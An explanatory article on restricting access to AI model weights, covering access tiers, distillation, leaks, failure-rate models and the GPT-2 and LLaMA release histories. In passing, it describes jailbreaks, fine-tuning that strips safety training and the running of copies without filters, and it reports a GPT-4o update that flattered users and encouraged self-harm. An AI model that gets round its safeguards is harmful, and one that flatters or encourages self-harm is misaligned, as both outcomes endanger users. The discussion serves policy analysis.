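# Restricting access to AI models, and why keeping them non-public tends not to last

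## What it means to keep an AI model non-public

A non-public AI model is one that the general public can neither use nor download. Its developer restricts it to its own staff or a limited group of approved users. Developers and governments hold models back to prevent misuse, to give defenders such as software companies time to prepare, or to protect a commercial or national lead. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when the American company OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its text generator GPT-2, and in 2026 it extends to some of the most capable models. Some observers argue that it seldom lasts, because one copy on someone else's machine, or one equivalent model from another developer, is enough to end the restriction.

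How true that is depends on what the developer withholds. The usual distinction between "open" and "closed" models is too coarse here, because a closed model may have millions of users or none outside the company.

### Weights and the hardware to run them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of a modest amount of program code and a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the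 finished file costs almost nothing.

To run the model, a computer loads the weights into memory and combines them with the user's text to compute an answer. Large models need graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips with their own fast memory, and the number needed depends largely on the size of the file. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) examined Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. The weights take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 405 gigabytes when rounded to 8 bits. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. They estimated that the 8-bit version needed at least eight of these chips, which would cost about $200,000, not including the servers.

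Newer models are larger still. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights according to its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026). vLLM is an open-source program for running models, and its guide, also titled *GLM-5.3*, explains how to serve the 8-bit version on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The 16-bit version needs several machines. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, says in *Kimi K3* (2026) that its model has 2.8 trillion weights.

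The hardware needed to run the largest downloadable models does keep some people out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai co-developed, concludes that the risk of misuse from these models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But anyone with the money can rent the hardware instead of buying it, and smaller models catch up. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer.

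A private server here means any machine outside the developer's control on which a copy of a model can run unmonitored, such as a gaming computer, a university cluster or a rented machine in a commercial data centre. The data centre's operator may know who is renting the machine, but the model's developer still can't see how the customer uses the model.

### Using a model without holding a copy

Most people who use AI have never had a copy of a model's weights. They have hosted access, which means their requests go to the developer's servers, where the weights are stored and the model runs, and only the answers come back. A request may come from a chat window or from another program through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange requests and replies. Either way, it passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can record it, block it or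 close the user's account.

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, called arrangements of this kind "structured access". In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) pointed out that a model is both information, a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does practical work. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane divided the necessary controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to escape the use controls.

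Developers can instead publish some of the information and withhold the rest. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that researchers at Microsoft built in 2019. Its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane's explanation was that technical know-how has no "sweet spot" at which a person knows enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

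A year later, Irene Solaiman of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face added terms for how openly a model is released. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Gating, which means admitting only selected people, is a separate choice in this scheme, since a developer can gate a hosted service or a download.

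Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, warn that placing models on a single line from closed to open can suggest that benefits and risks increase together with openness, which nobody has established. They prefer to ask which part of a model a developer shares, what people may do with it, and which group gets it. Their point is sound, because one model can be at several places on the line at once. A company might give its own engineers a version without filters, let outside researchers retrain another under supervision, and offer the public a chat window. But the line works well enough for the narrower question of what a developer can still do after release, and four positions on it cover most cases.

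### Four degrees of access

When a model is for **internal use only**, nobody outside the developer can use it, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Solaiman's examples are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher, both of which their makers announced but did not release. The developer has full control over the model, and outsiders can learn little about it beyond what the developer chooses to publish.

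In a **gated release**, the developer or a government approves each user. The best-known current example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners in 2026. The developer's control depends on whether approved users get hosted access or the file itself. A host can revoke access at any time. Solaiman considers gated downloads unreliable because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot see them do it. She cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after its makers first offered a hosted version. She still considers gating a useful obstacle.

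**Public hosted access.** Anyone can sign up to use the model, sometimes for a fee, but users don't receive the weights. Shevlane gives OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example, although its users still needed approval at first. OpenAI generally considered some uses safe, prohibited others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could change these rules over time.

A model has **open weights** when anyone may download its weights, run the model and modify it. The term is narrower than "open source" because most developers who publish weights do not release the training data or training code.

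Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Safeguards here are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans. Once someone downloads a copy of the model, the host can no longer take any of the listed steps for that copy.

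| Degree of access | Who can use the model | Can the developer monitor use? | Refuse requests and ban users? | Repair safeguards? | Withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gated release, hosted | Approved users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gated release, downloaded | Approved users, and anyone to whom they pass the file | No | Only before handing over the file | Only where holders install the update | No |
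| Public hosted access | Anyone who signs up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | No | No | Only where holders install the update | No |

A "yes" in the table indicates only that the developer has the means. Hosted models remain open to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own material. Toh and Jain describe an experiment in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. The host can still detect this kind of attack and cut the attacker off.

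### Why nobody can take open weights back

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year, it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than three million times a month. If testers found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it could not change or withdraw the copies they had already downloaded.

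Taking down a released model helps only a little. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the file, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a determined person can get it from someone who stored it or posted it elsewhere. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" for this reason, since a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot undo the release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, therefore places the critical boundary on the spectrum of access at the point where weights become public.

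Safeguards are less reliable once people can run their own copies of a model. Filters are separate programs, so anyone running a private copy can leave them off. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Altered versions then circulate too. Hugging Face shows about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month and already lists 3 fine-tuned and 37 compressed versions. Licences can forbid harmful uses, but they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

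People also value open weights partly because they are permanent, so the developer's inability to interfere with a released model is a benefit as well as a risk. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, lists the benefits of open weights alongside the risks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026). A hospital or laboratory with its own copy of a model need not send data to the developer, and no company can alter or retire that copy.

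Weights can also get out through theft or a leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could run the model on a private server without its safeguards, and without the concerns about reputation and legal liability that restrain a company.

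### Distillation

Developers can copy some of a strong model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs. They send the strong model a large number of questions, collect the answers, and train the second model on the question-answer pairs.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make them smaller and cheaper. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published distilled versions of its reasoning model R1, and Solaiman and colleagues note that the small ones run on a personal computer. An outsider with only hosted access to a model can try to distil it too. Shevlane discussed this as "model stealing" and suggested a quota on queries as one defence. The copy is imperfect, but it belongs to whoever trained it, and the original developer's filters and bans do not apply to it.

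### The weights, the use and the ability

A developer may be trying to restrict access to a model's weights, use of the model, or the ability itself. Distillation shows that a developer can succeed at one of these while failing at another.

Restricting the weights means keeping the file on machines that the developer controls. This is mostly a computer security problem, and the restriction ends the first time someone steals, leaks or publishes the file.

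Restricting the use of a model means deciding who may send it requests and for what purposes. Small failures are common, such as an approved user sharing a password or a stranger finding a jailbreak. As long as the weights are secure, the developer can close the account or fix the filter, so a lapse need not end the restriction.

The ability is what the model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software. A developer can slow its spread by keeping methods secret and making distillation harder, but it can't control what other companies train with their own data and chips, and they have been quick to follow. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, 2026) estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For hacking skills, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through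 most of 2025. A given ability also becomes cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has dropped by a factor of about five to ten each year.

Suppose a company keeps its weights secure and vets every user, and six months later another developer publishes the weights of a model that is just as good at breaking into computers. The company's restrictions still hold, but an attacker can download the other model and run it on a private server.

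## The case for holding models back, and the argument that it cannot last

Whether holding a model back is worthwhile depends on what the restriction achieves while it lasts, and on how long that is.

### What restriction can achieve

Restriction does most to stop people with few resources. An intelligence agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal a model, distil it or obtain a foreign equivalent, while a lone amateur who wants to break into a school's computers usually has to use what is publicly available. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this into a formula. If a group has probability *a* of getting an equivalent model by a certain date without a release, then a release raises its expected ability by *q*(1 − *a*), where *q* measures how useful the model is to that group. For opportunistic attackers *a* is close to zero, so a release gives them almost all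 of *q*, while a state that would probably have found a substitute anyway gains much less.

Toh and Jain note that vetting access to a powerful hosted model also ties its use to identifiable people and institutions and leaves a record, which helps anyone who later investigates an attack. Keeping the weights private limits how many unknown copies and altered versions can exist.

Holding a model back also gives defenders time. Software companies can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". Many of the measures she lists need no AI, such as training power grid operators, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

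Rivals learn less from a model they can't inspect. If its developers also neither publish nor leak their methods, others have to rely on what the open-source community knows, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) estimates is perhaps several months behind the leaders. A company may value that lead for commercial reasons, and a government may value it for military ones.

The last reason for holding a model back is that nobody can recall published weights if releasing them proves to be a mistake, while a developer that waits can still release them later. This matters most for the newest models, because their dangers may be unfamiliar. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points out that people may discover a dangerous ability only after the release. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, applies the same reasoning to governments,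 arguing that even those that see no need to restrain AI now should avoid steps that would make restraint impossible later.

Restricting access to a model takes away some or all of what outsiders can do with open weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that open weights let outsiders study how a model works, repeat earlier experiments and decide for themselves which answers are acceptable. Restriction can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), defenders in allied countries need the same abilities that worry governments, such as finding software flaws.

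### Why one departure is enough

The researcher Andy Matuschak's short note *Preventing AI proliferation seems hard* (July 2023) argues against relying on restriction. He was wary of plans for a few organisations to keep exclusive control of powerful AI, which he called "an unstable equilibrium prone to defection and slips". Better algorithms keep lowering the cost of training a model independently, he wrote, and attackers break into valuable computer systems fairly routinely. He also asked about former employees of the big AI companies.

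The argument behind the note is that an ability stays restricted only as long as everyone who holds the model guards it and everyone who can build an equivalent declines to publish. The number of people who have to cooperate grows as training gets cheaper. Any one of them can end the restriction, whether through carelessness, malice or a belief that release is right. The restriction doesn't return afterwards, because other people keep their copies.

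The last step makes the arrangement especially unstable. An oil cartel can survive a member that pumps too much, because that member can cut back the following year, but a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

### Three ways to fail

Not every lapse has this effect. If a stranger gets into a hosted model with a partner company's password, the developer can restore the restriction by closing the account, though this doesn't undo any harm already done. Such an incident is poor evidence that restriction can't last, even if news reports call it a leak.

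It is worse if somebody obtains a private copy, by stealing the weights or by keeping a file that the developer supplied in confidence, because the developer can't cut the holder off. Barnett thinks the authorities might still stop the file from spreading further if only a few people have it, but they would find it extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy. The weights of the largest open models total around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even an honest developer couldn't prove that it had deleted a model, because training spreads copies over many chips and saves intermediate versions. Still, a foreign intelligence service that steals a model and keeps it secret doesn't give ordinary criminals access to it.

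Restricted access ends when a copy of the model becomes public or a rival publishes an equivalent model. The argument that restriction cannot last is mainly about these two events, and about private copies in so far as they lead to either one.

### When everyone means well

Restriction can also fail without theft or bad intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on their own judgement of the common good, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group. The philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse". One of their examples is *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. Probably only four governments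 knew the mechanism, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

In the mathematical version, the step has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows V. Each of N people estimates it with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Let p be the probability that one person mistakes a harmful step for a good one. That person holds back with probability 1 − p, and all N hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

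1 − (1 − p)^N.

In one of the paper's examples, V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single person wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. The chance rises, even though each person is no more reckless than before, because the most optimistic of the four decides for the whole group.

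The formula also applies to developers. Here N is the number of developers that have a model of a certain ability, and p is the chance that a given developer releases its model within a year. If p is 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one release within a year is 40% with ten developers and 64% with twenty.

This is the chance of a release, which may or may not be harmful. If publishing the model would do more good than harm, it is fortunate that one willing developer is enough. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and might have kept quiet if the decision had been left to a majority. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, is much more favorable to people who act alone. The curse explains why a restriction is fragile, but whether the restriction was a good idea is a separate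 question.

### How long a restriction might last

Restricting access can fail in ways other than publication by another developer. To show how these risks combine, we can give each a monthly rate: 0.01 for theft of the weights, 0.02 for misuse of approved access that leaves someone with an independent copy, and 0.12 for a rival that matches the model and publishes its own. These numbers are again illustrative. A rate of 0.12 means roughly a 12% chance that a rival will do this in the coming month, if none has already.

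Commey uses a standard result: if the routes are independent and their rates stay constant, the average time to the first failure is one divided by the sum of the rates. Here the sum is 0.15 a month, so the restriction lasts 1/0.15 = 6.7 months on average. The actual time could vary widely, with a 41% chance of lasting at least six months and a 17% chance of lasting at least a year.

| Illustrative case | Total monthly rate | Average duration |
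|---|---|---|
| All three routes open | 0.15 | 6.7 months |
| No theft | 0.14 | 7.1 months |
| No theft and no misuse of approved access | 0.12 | 8.3 months |
| All routes open, but rivals half as likely to match and publish | 0.09 | 11.1 months |

Preventing all theft would gain the developer only about two weeks, because the rival causes the first failure in four cases out of five. Slowing the rival would gain far more time, but the developer has little control over the rival. Security against theft is still worthwhile, because a theft in the first month would give attackers the model long before the rival was likely to publish one.

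### If the assumptions are wrong

Both calculations treat events as independent, but developers watch one another, read the same test results and may fall under the same laws. If ten developers always made the same choice, the chance of a release would be 5%, the same as for one. If no two ever released in the same year, the chance would be 50%. Links between developers can therefore reduce the 40% a great deal but can't raise it much, as long as each still has a 5% chance.

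The routes may also depend on each other. Thieves who copy the weights could also steal the company's notes on how it trained the model and pass them to a rival, which would catch up sooner. In that case, preventing theft would gain more than two weeks.

The assumption of constant rates is probably less accurate. A rival rarely matches a new model in the first week. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead, the others work out how, and the gap closes again. Suppose that the rival always needs 8.3 months, the average implied by a rate of 0.12, and that the other two rates stay the same. The average duration rises only to 7.4 months, but the chance of lasting at least six months rises from 41% to 84%. Defenders can plan around a lag that is fairly regular, and Epoch AI most recently put the lag for hacking skills at six to seven months.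 But SemiAnalysis found that the cycle is speeding up, with open models taking half as long in each generation as in the one before to catch up with the first closed model of its kind.

In Commey's model, matching a restricted AI model means being an adequate substitute for it on a particular task. An AI model may be good enough to find flaws in software without being able to carry out a whole intrusion, so a restriction can fail for one use while it still works for another.

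### Who publishes first, and what the others do next

Publishing is also a strategic choice. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer cares about its position relative to its best competitor. Publishing a model brings in outside help, such as bug fixes and new recruits, but it also helps competitors. In the model, if everyone else stays closed, a developer is better off publishing when its own gain is larger than the resulting rise in the best competitor's position.

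Suppose the leader has 100 points and a follower has 70. If the follower publishes, it gains 5 points and the leader gains 1, so the gap narrows from 30 to 26. If the leader publishes, it gains 3 points and the follower gains 10, so the gap narrows to 23. The follower therefore has a reason to publish and the leader does not. The model counts only scientific progress and leaves out revenue and misuse, but its main prediction fits what companies do. Alibaba and DeepSeek in China have mostly chosen open weights, and Özcan and colleagues add that the French company Mistral presents its open models as a way for France to gain independence in AI.

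A developer has less reason to withhold a model once a rival has published an equivalent. The developer still pays for vetting, turns away customers and keeps some defenders waiting, while attackers can use the rival's model. Commey considers the extreme case, in which a hostile state already has a substitute. Withholding the model no longer limits that state, so it makes sense only if the misuse it prevents among everyone else, together with the risk of lasting damage, outweighs what defenders and other users lose.

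Competition weakens other kinds of restraint in the same way. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, warns in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a single defector could lead many companies to lower their safeguards at once.

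### What a delay is worth

A restriction can be worth having even if it lasts only seven months. Toner accepts most of the argument that restrictions cannot last, but still supports delay. She points out that the cost of building the best model in the world keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. She compares this to the uranium needed for a bomb shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough, and anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. Permanent restriction of AI would become just as intrusive, and less and less effective. But she thinks that holding back the newest abilities for a limited time is valuable if people use that time to prepare.

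Faster defenders are more likely to finish their work before the restriction fails. In Commey's model, if they complete it at rate m and the restriction fails at rate r, they finish first with probability m/(m + r). At the illustrative failure rate of 0.15 a month, defenders who need three months on average have a 69% chance of finishing first, and those who need a year have a 36% chance. A software company that can patch its own product may benefit from such a delay, while a hospital with old equipment may not.

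Restriction can also leave attackers ahead for longer if skilled attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by publication in 31%, lasting control in 18%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are weak evidence about the real world because they depend on the ranges Commey chose, and wider ranges raised the share for lasting control to 32%. A more informative result is that lasting control did best where casual misuse was severe and skilled attackers were slow to find substitutes.

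Societies may not use the time gained by restriction at all. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that the public dislikes paying to prepare for a disaster and tends to act only after the first one. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Anthropic's Mythos, but raises the concern that efforts to keep people out will divert money and attention from repairing weak systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, concludes that if restriction gains only a few months, strengthening defences is the urgent task. This argument about priorities is compatible with a short delay.

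### Expensive chips and few competitors

Another reply is that the largest models need costly hardware, which is hard to hide. Barnett's figures support this for training. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. But the finished model can run on only a few GPUs, which are much easier to conceal. Hardware is therefore a serious obstacle to building an equivalent model, but less of an obstacle to running an existing copy.

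Even the obstacle to training shrinks, because the computing needed to reach a given ability falls over time. Barnett collects estimates of this decline that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a training run needs 100,000 GPUs now, a run of the same length for the same ability would need about 11,000 in two years at the lower rate and about 30 at the higher one.

Few companies can afford to compete at the top. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new leading model in the billions of dollars. With three developers instead of ten, and p still at 5%, the chance of a release falls from 40% to 14%. But a competitor can end a restriction by matching the restricted model, even if better models exist by then, and more companies can do that each month. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation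 to Advanced AI*, expect control over the spread of AI to become less feasible for this reason.

Developers also differ in how likely they are to publish. If nine of them have a 5% chance each and the tenth, which publishes most of its models, has a 60% chance, the chance of at least one release is about 75%. The tenth developer adds more to that risk than the other nine combined, since the chance that at least one of those nine publishes is only about 37%.

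### Norms and laws

Norms or laws can change what developers do, and sometimes they have worked. In 1974, Bostrom and colleagues recount, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced broadly accepted guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone become less willing to do so. They might follow an existing law, for example, or hold a vote. Even without talking to the others, a developer can ask why it is the only one in favour of a release, and demand stronger evidence before going ahead.

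If ten developers all followed such a rule, their choices would no longer be independent and the 40% would not apply. But it is hard to get every developer to follow it. National laws can turn a disagreement between companies into one between countries, and the country with the most favorable view of release is the most likely to allow it. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, expects in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that if the United States banned open models above a certain size, another country would eventually train and publish them.

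The control of nuclear weapons is only a partly encouraging precedent for restricting AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan note in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it took decades of diplomacy and relied on the difficulty of building the weapons without enriched uranium. AI has no equally firm physical bottleneck, and its basic methods are well known. They also cite the US government's attempt to limit the spread of encryption software through export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations eventually undid those restrictions.

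### Marginal risk

Both supporters and opponents of restriction need to show how much marginal risk a release would create. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the additional risk society faces from an open model, compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search. For instance, a model that can explain how a virus spreads adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

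They propose six steps for estimating the risk that open models add. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models increase the risk, assesses how easily society could defend itself against the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When the researchers applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the studies incomplete.

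How much risk open models add depends on the threat. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that they added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable added risk, because open image models had made such pictures easy for amateurs to produce and plausible defences were hard to find. Their judgement on software flaws needs updating now that a model such as Mythos can find and exploit unknown flaws, but few developers supply the evidence for an update. Tse and colleagues observed in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare new models with what is already available.

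The method's authors acknowledge that it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The result also depends on the baseline, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that AI developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already on the market.

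The second comparison fits the instability argument, since it lets a developer say that a rival's release has made its own almost harmless. This may be true of one release. But if each company goes only slightly further than the last, every step can look small while the total risk keeps growing, a problem that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens to a frog in slowly heating water. The post *Marginal Risk is BS* gives an example in which ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month and together raise it by about 10%. Comparing each new model with a baseline from a fixed date, such as 2023, as well as with its latest rival would show both the latest increase in risk and the total increase since that date.

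## GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral: three early attempts to limit access, 2019 to 2024

Between 2019 and 2024, three developers tried to control who could hold the weights of a language model. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 from everyone except a few partners, Meta gave LLaMA to researchers it had approved, and Mistral gave selected customers a model that later became known as "miqu". All three models are far behind current ones, and in May 2024 the programmer Simon Willison (2024) pointed to instructions for training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20. The cases are still useful because each restriction ended in a different way.

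### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the weights, training code and training data. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It released only a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size.

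OpenAI did not expect to keep the ability to itself. It wrote that some researchers could already reproduce the work and publish it. It thought withholding the model would initially limit how many organisations could do so and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

In May, OpenAI adopted a "staged release", publishing increasingly large versions and watching what people did with each. It released four versions, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million on 20 August and 1.5 billion on 5 November. From May, partners could also study the two largest versions before their public release.

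OpenAI published a progress report, *GPT-2* (2019), with the August version. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had chosen which of the model's samples to show. Other developers were cooperating. Hugging Face decided against publishing a large GPT-2 model, and so did the makers of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model.

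Two days later, on 22 August, researchers at Brown University replicated the full model, according to PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of threats to AI systems. Two of them, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, were master's students with no experience in language modelling. Their paper, *OpenGPT-2*, explains how they did it. OpenAI had disclosed that its training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so the students collected links of the same kind, extracted the English text and removed duplicates. They did not have OpenAI's training code, so they adapted Grover's and left most of its settings alone. Grover's code made it much easier to build a competitor to the model OpenAI was withholding, even though the Grover team had withheld its own largest model.

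The students tested how well their model predicted unfamiliar text, and it scored about as well as OpenAI's on most of the test collections. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, with Google supplying the computing, and said slower methods would be considerably cheaper. They said they published the model because so many other people could do the same that secrecy offered little protection, and because language models were the best available tool for detecting text from other language models. OpenWebText, their substitute for the training data, stayed useful for much longer than the model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes renewed interest in it after chatbots became popular.

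OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The full model's text also seemed only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, with readers scoring them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10.

OpenAI restricted the full model for 264 days, but the two Brown students published their equivalent after 189. GPT-2 is only moderate evidence that restrictions cannot last, because OpenAI had been lifting this one in stages since May and had said in August that it planned to finish within a few months. It is better evidence that one group willing to publish is enough to undermine a restriction. Several other groups had the same ability but kept their models private, which made little difference once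 the students released theirs.

People disagreed at the time about whether the exercise had been worthwhile. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, valued it as a precedent because he expected the field to need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and somebody had to create the first ones.

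### LLaMA, February to July 2023

Meta took a different approach with LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), Meta argued that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, which slowed work on problems such as bias and false statements. It would therefore give LLaMA to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, deciding case by case, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. Meta set these conditions "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

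Approved researchers received the model weights, so this was a gated download. The vetting may not have been strict. The Decoder cited many Reddit comments saying that Meta had granted access with few questions. By July, Meta had received more than 100,000 requests, according to IT-Online (2023).

The restriction lasted seven days. On 3 March someone posted the files on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets people who download a file share pieces of it with one another. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked copy with the official one and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta would not discuss where the copy came from but acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". The most likely source is someone Meta had approved, since only approved people were supposed to have the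 files.

Meta tried to contain the leak. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes a copyright complaint that got one copy removed from GitHub. But a torrent has no central server from which a company can have the file deleted.

At first, most people could do little with the leaked model. It could continue a text but had not been trained to answer questions, and running it took technical skill. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that hardware would be the main constraint, because most people did not own machines that could run the largest version.

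That constraint weakened within a week, at least for the smaller versions. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook. It compresses the model by rounding each weight to 4 bits, which is called quantisation. This shrank the smallest model, which has 7 billion weights, to a file of about 4 gigabytes. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described running that model on a laptop the same night and the 13-billion-weight version the next morning. Meta claimed that the larger of these outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests. By 12 March another programmer had the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, although it took about ten seconds to produce each fragment of a word. A day later it ran on a phone, even more slowly.

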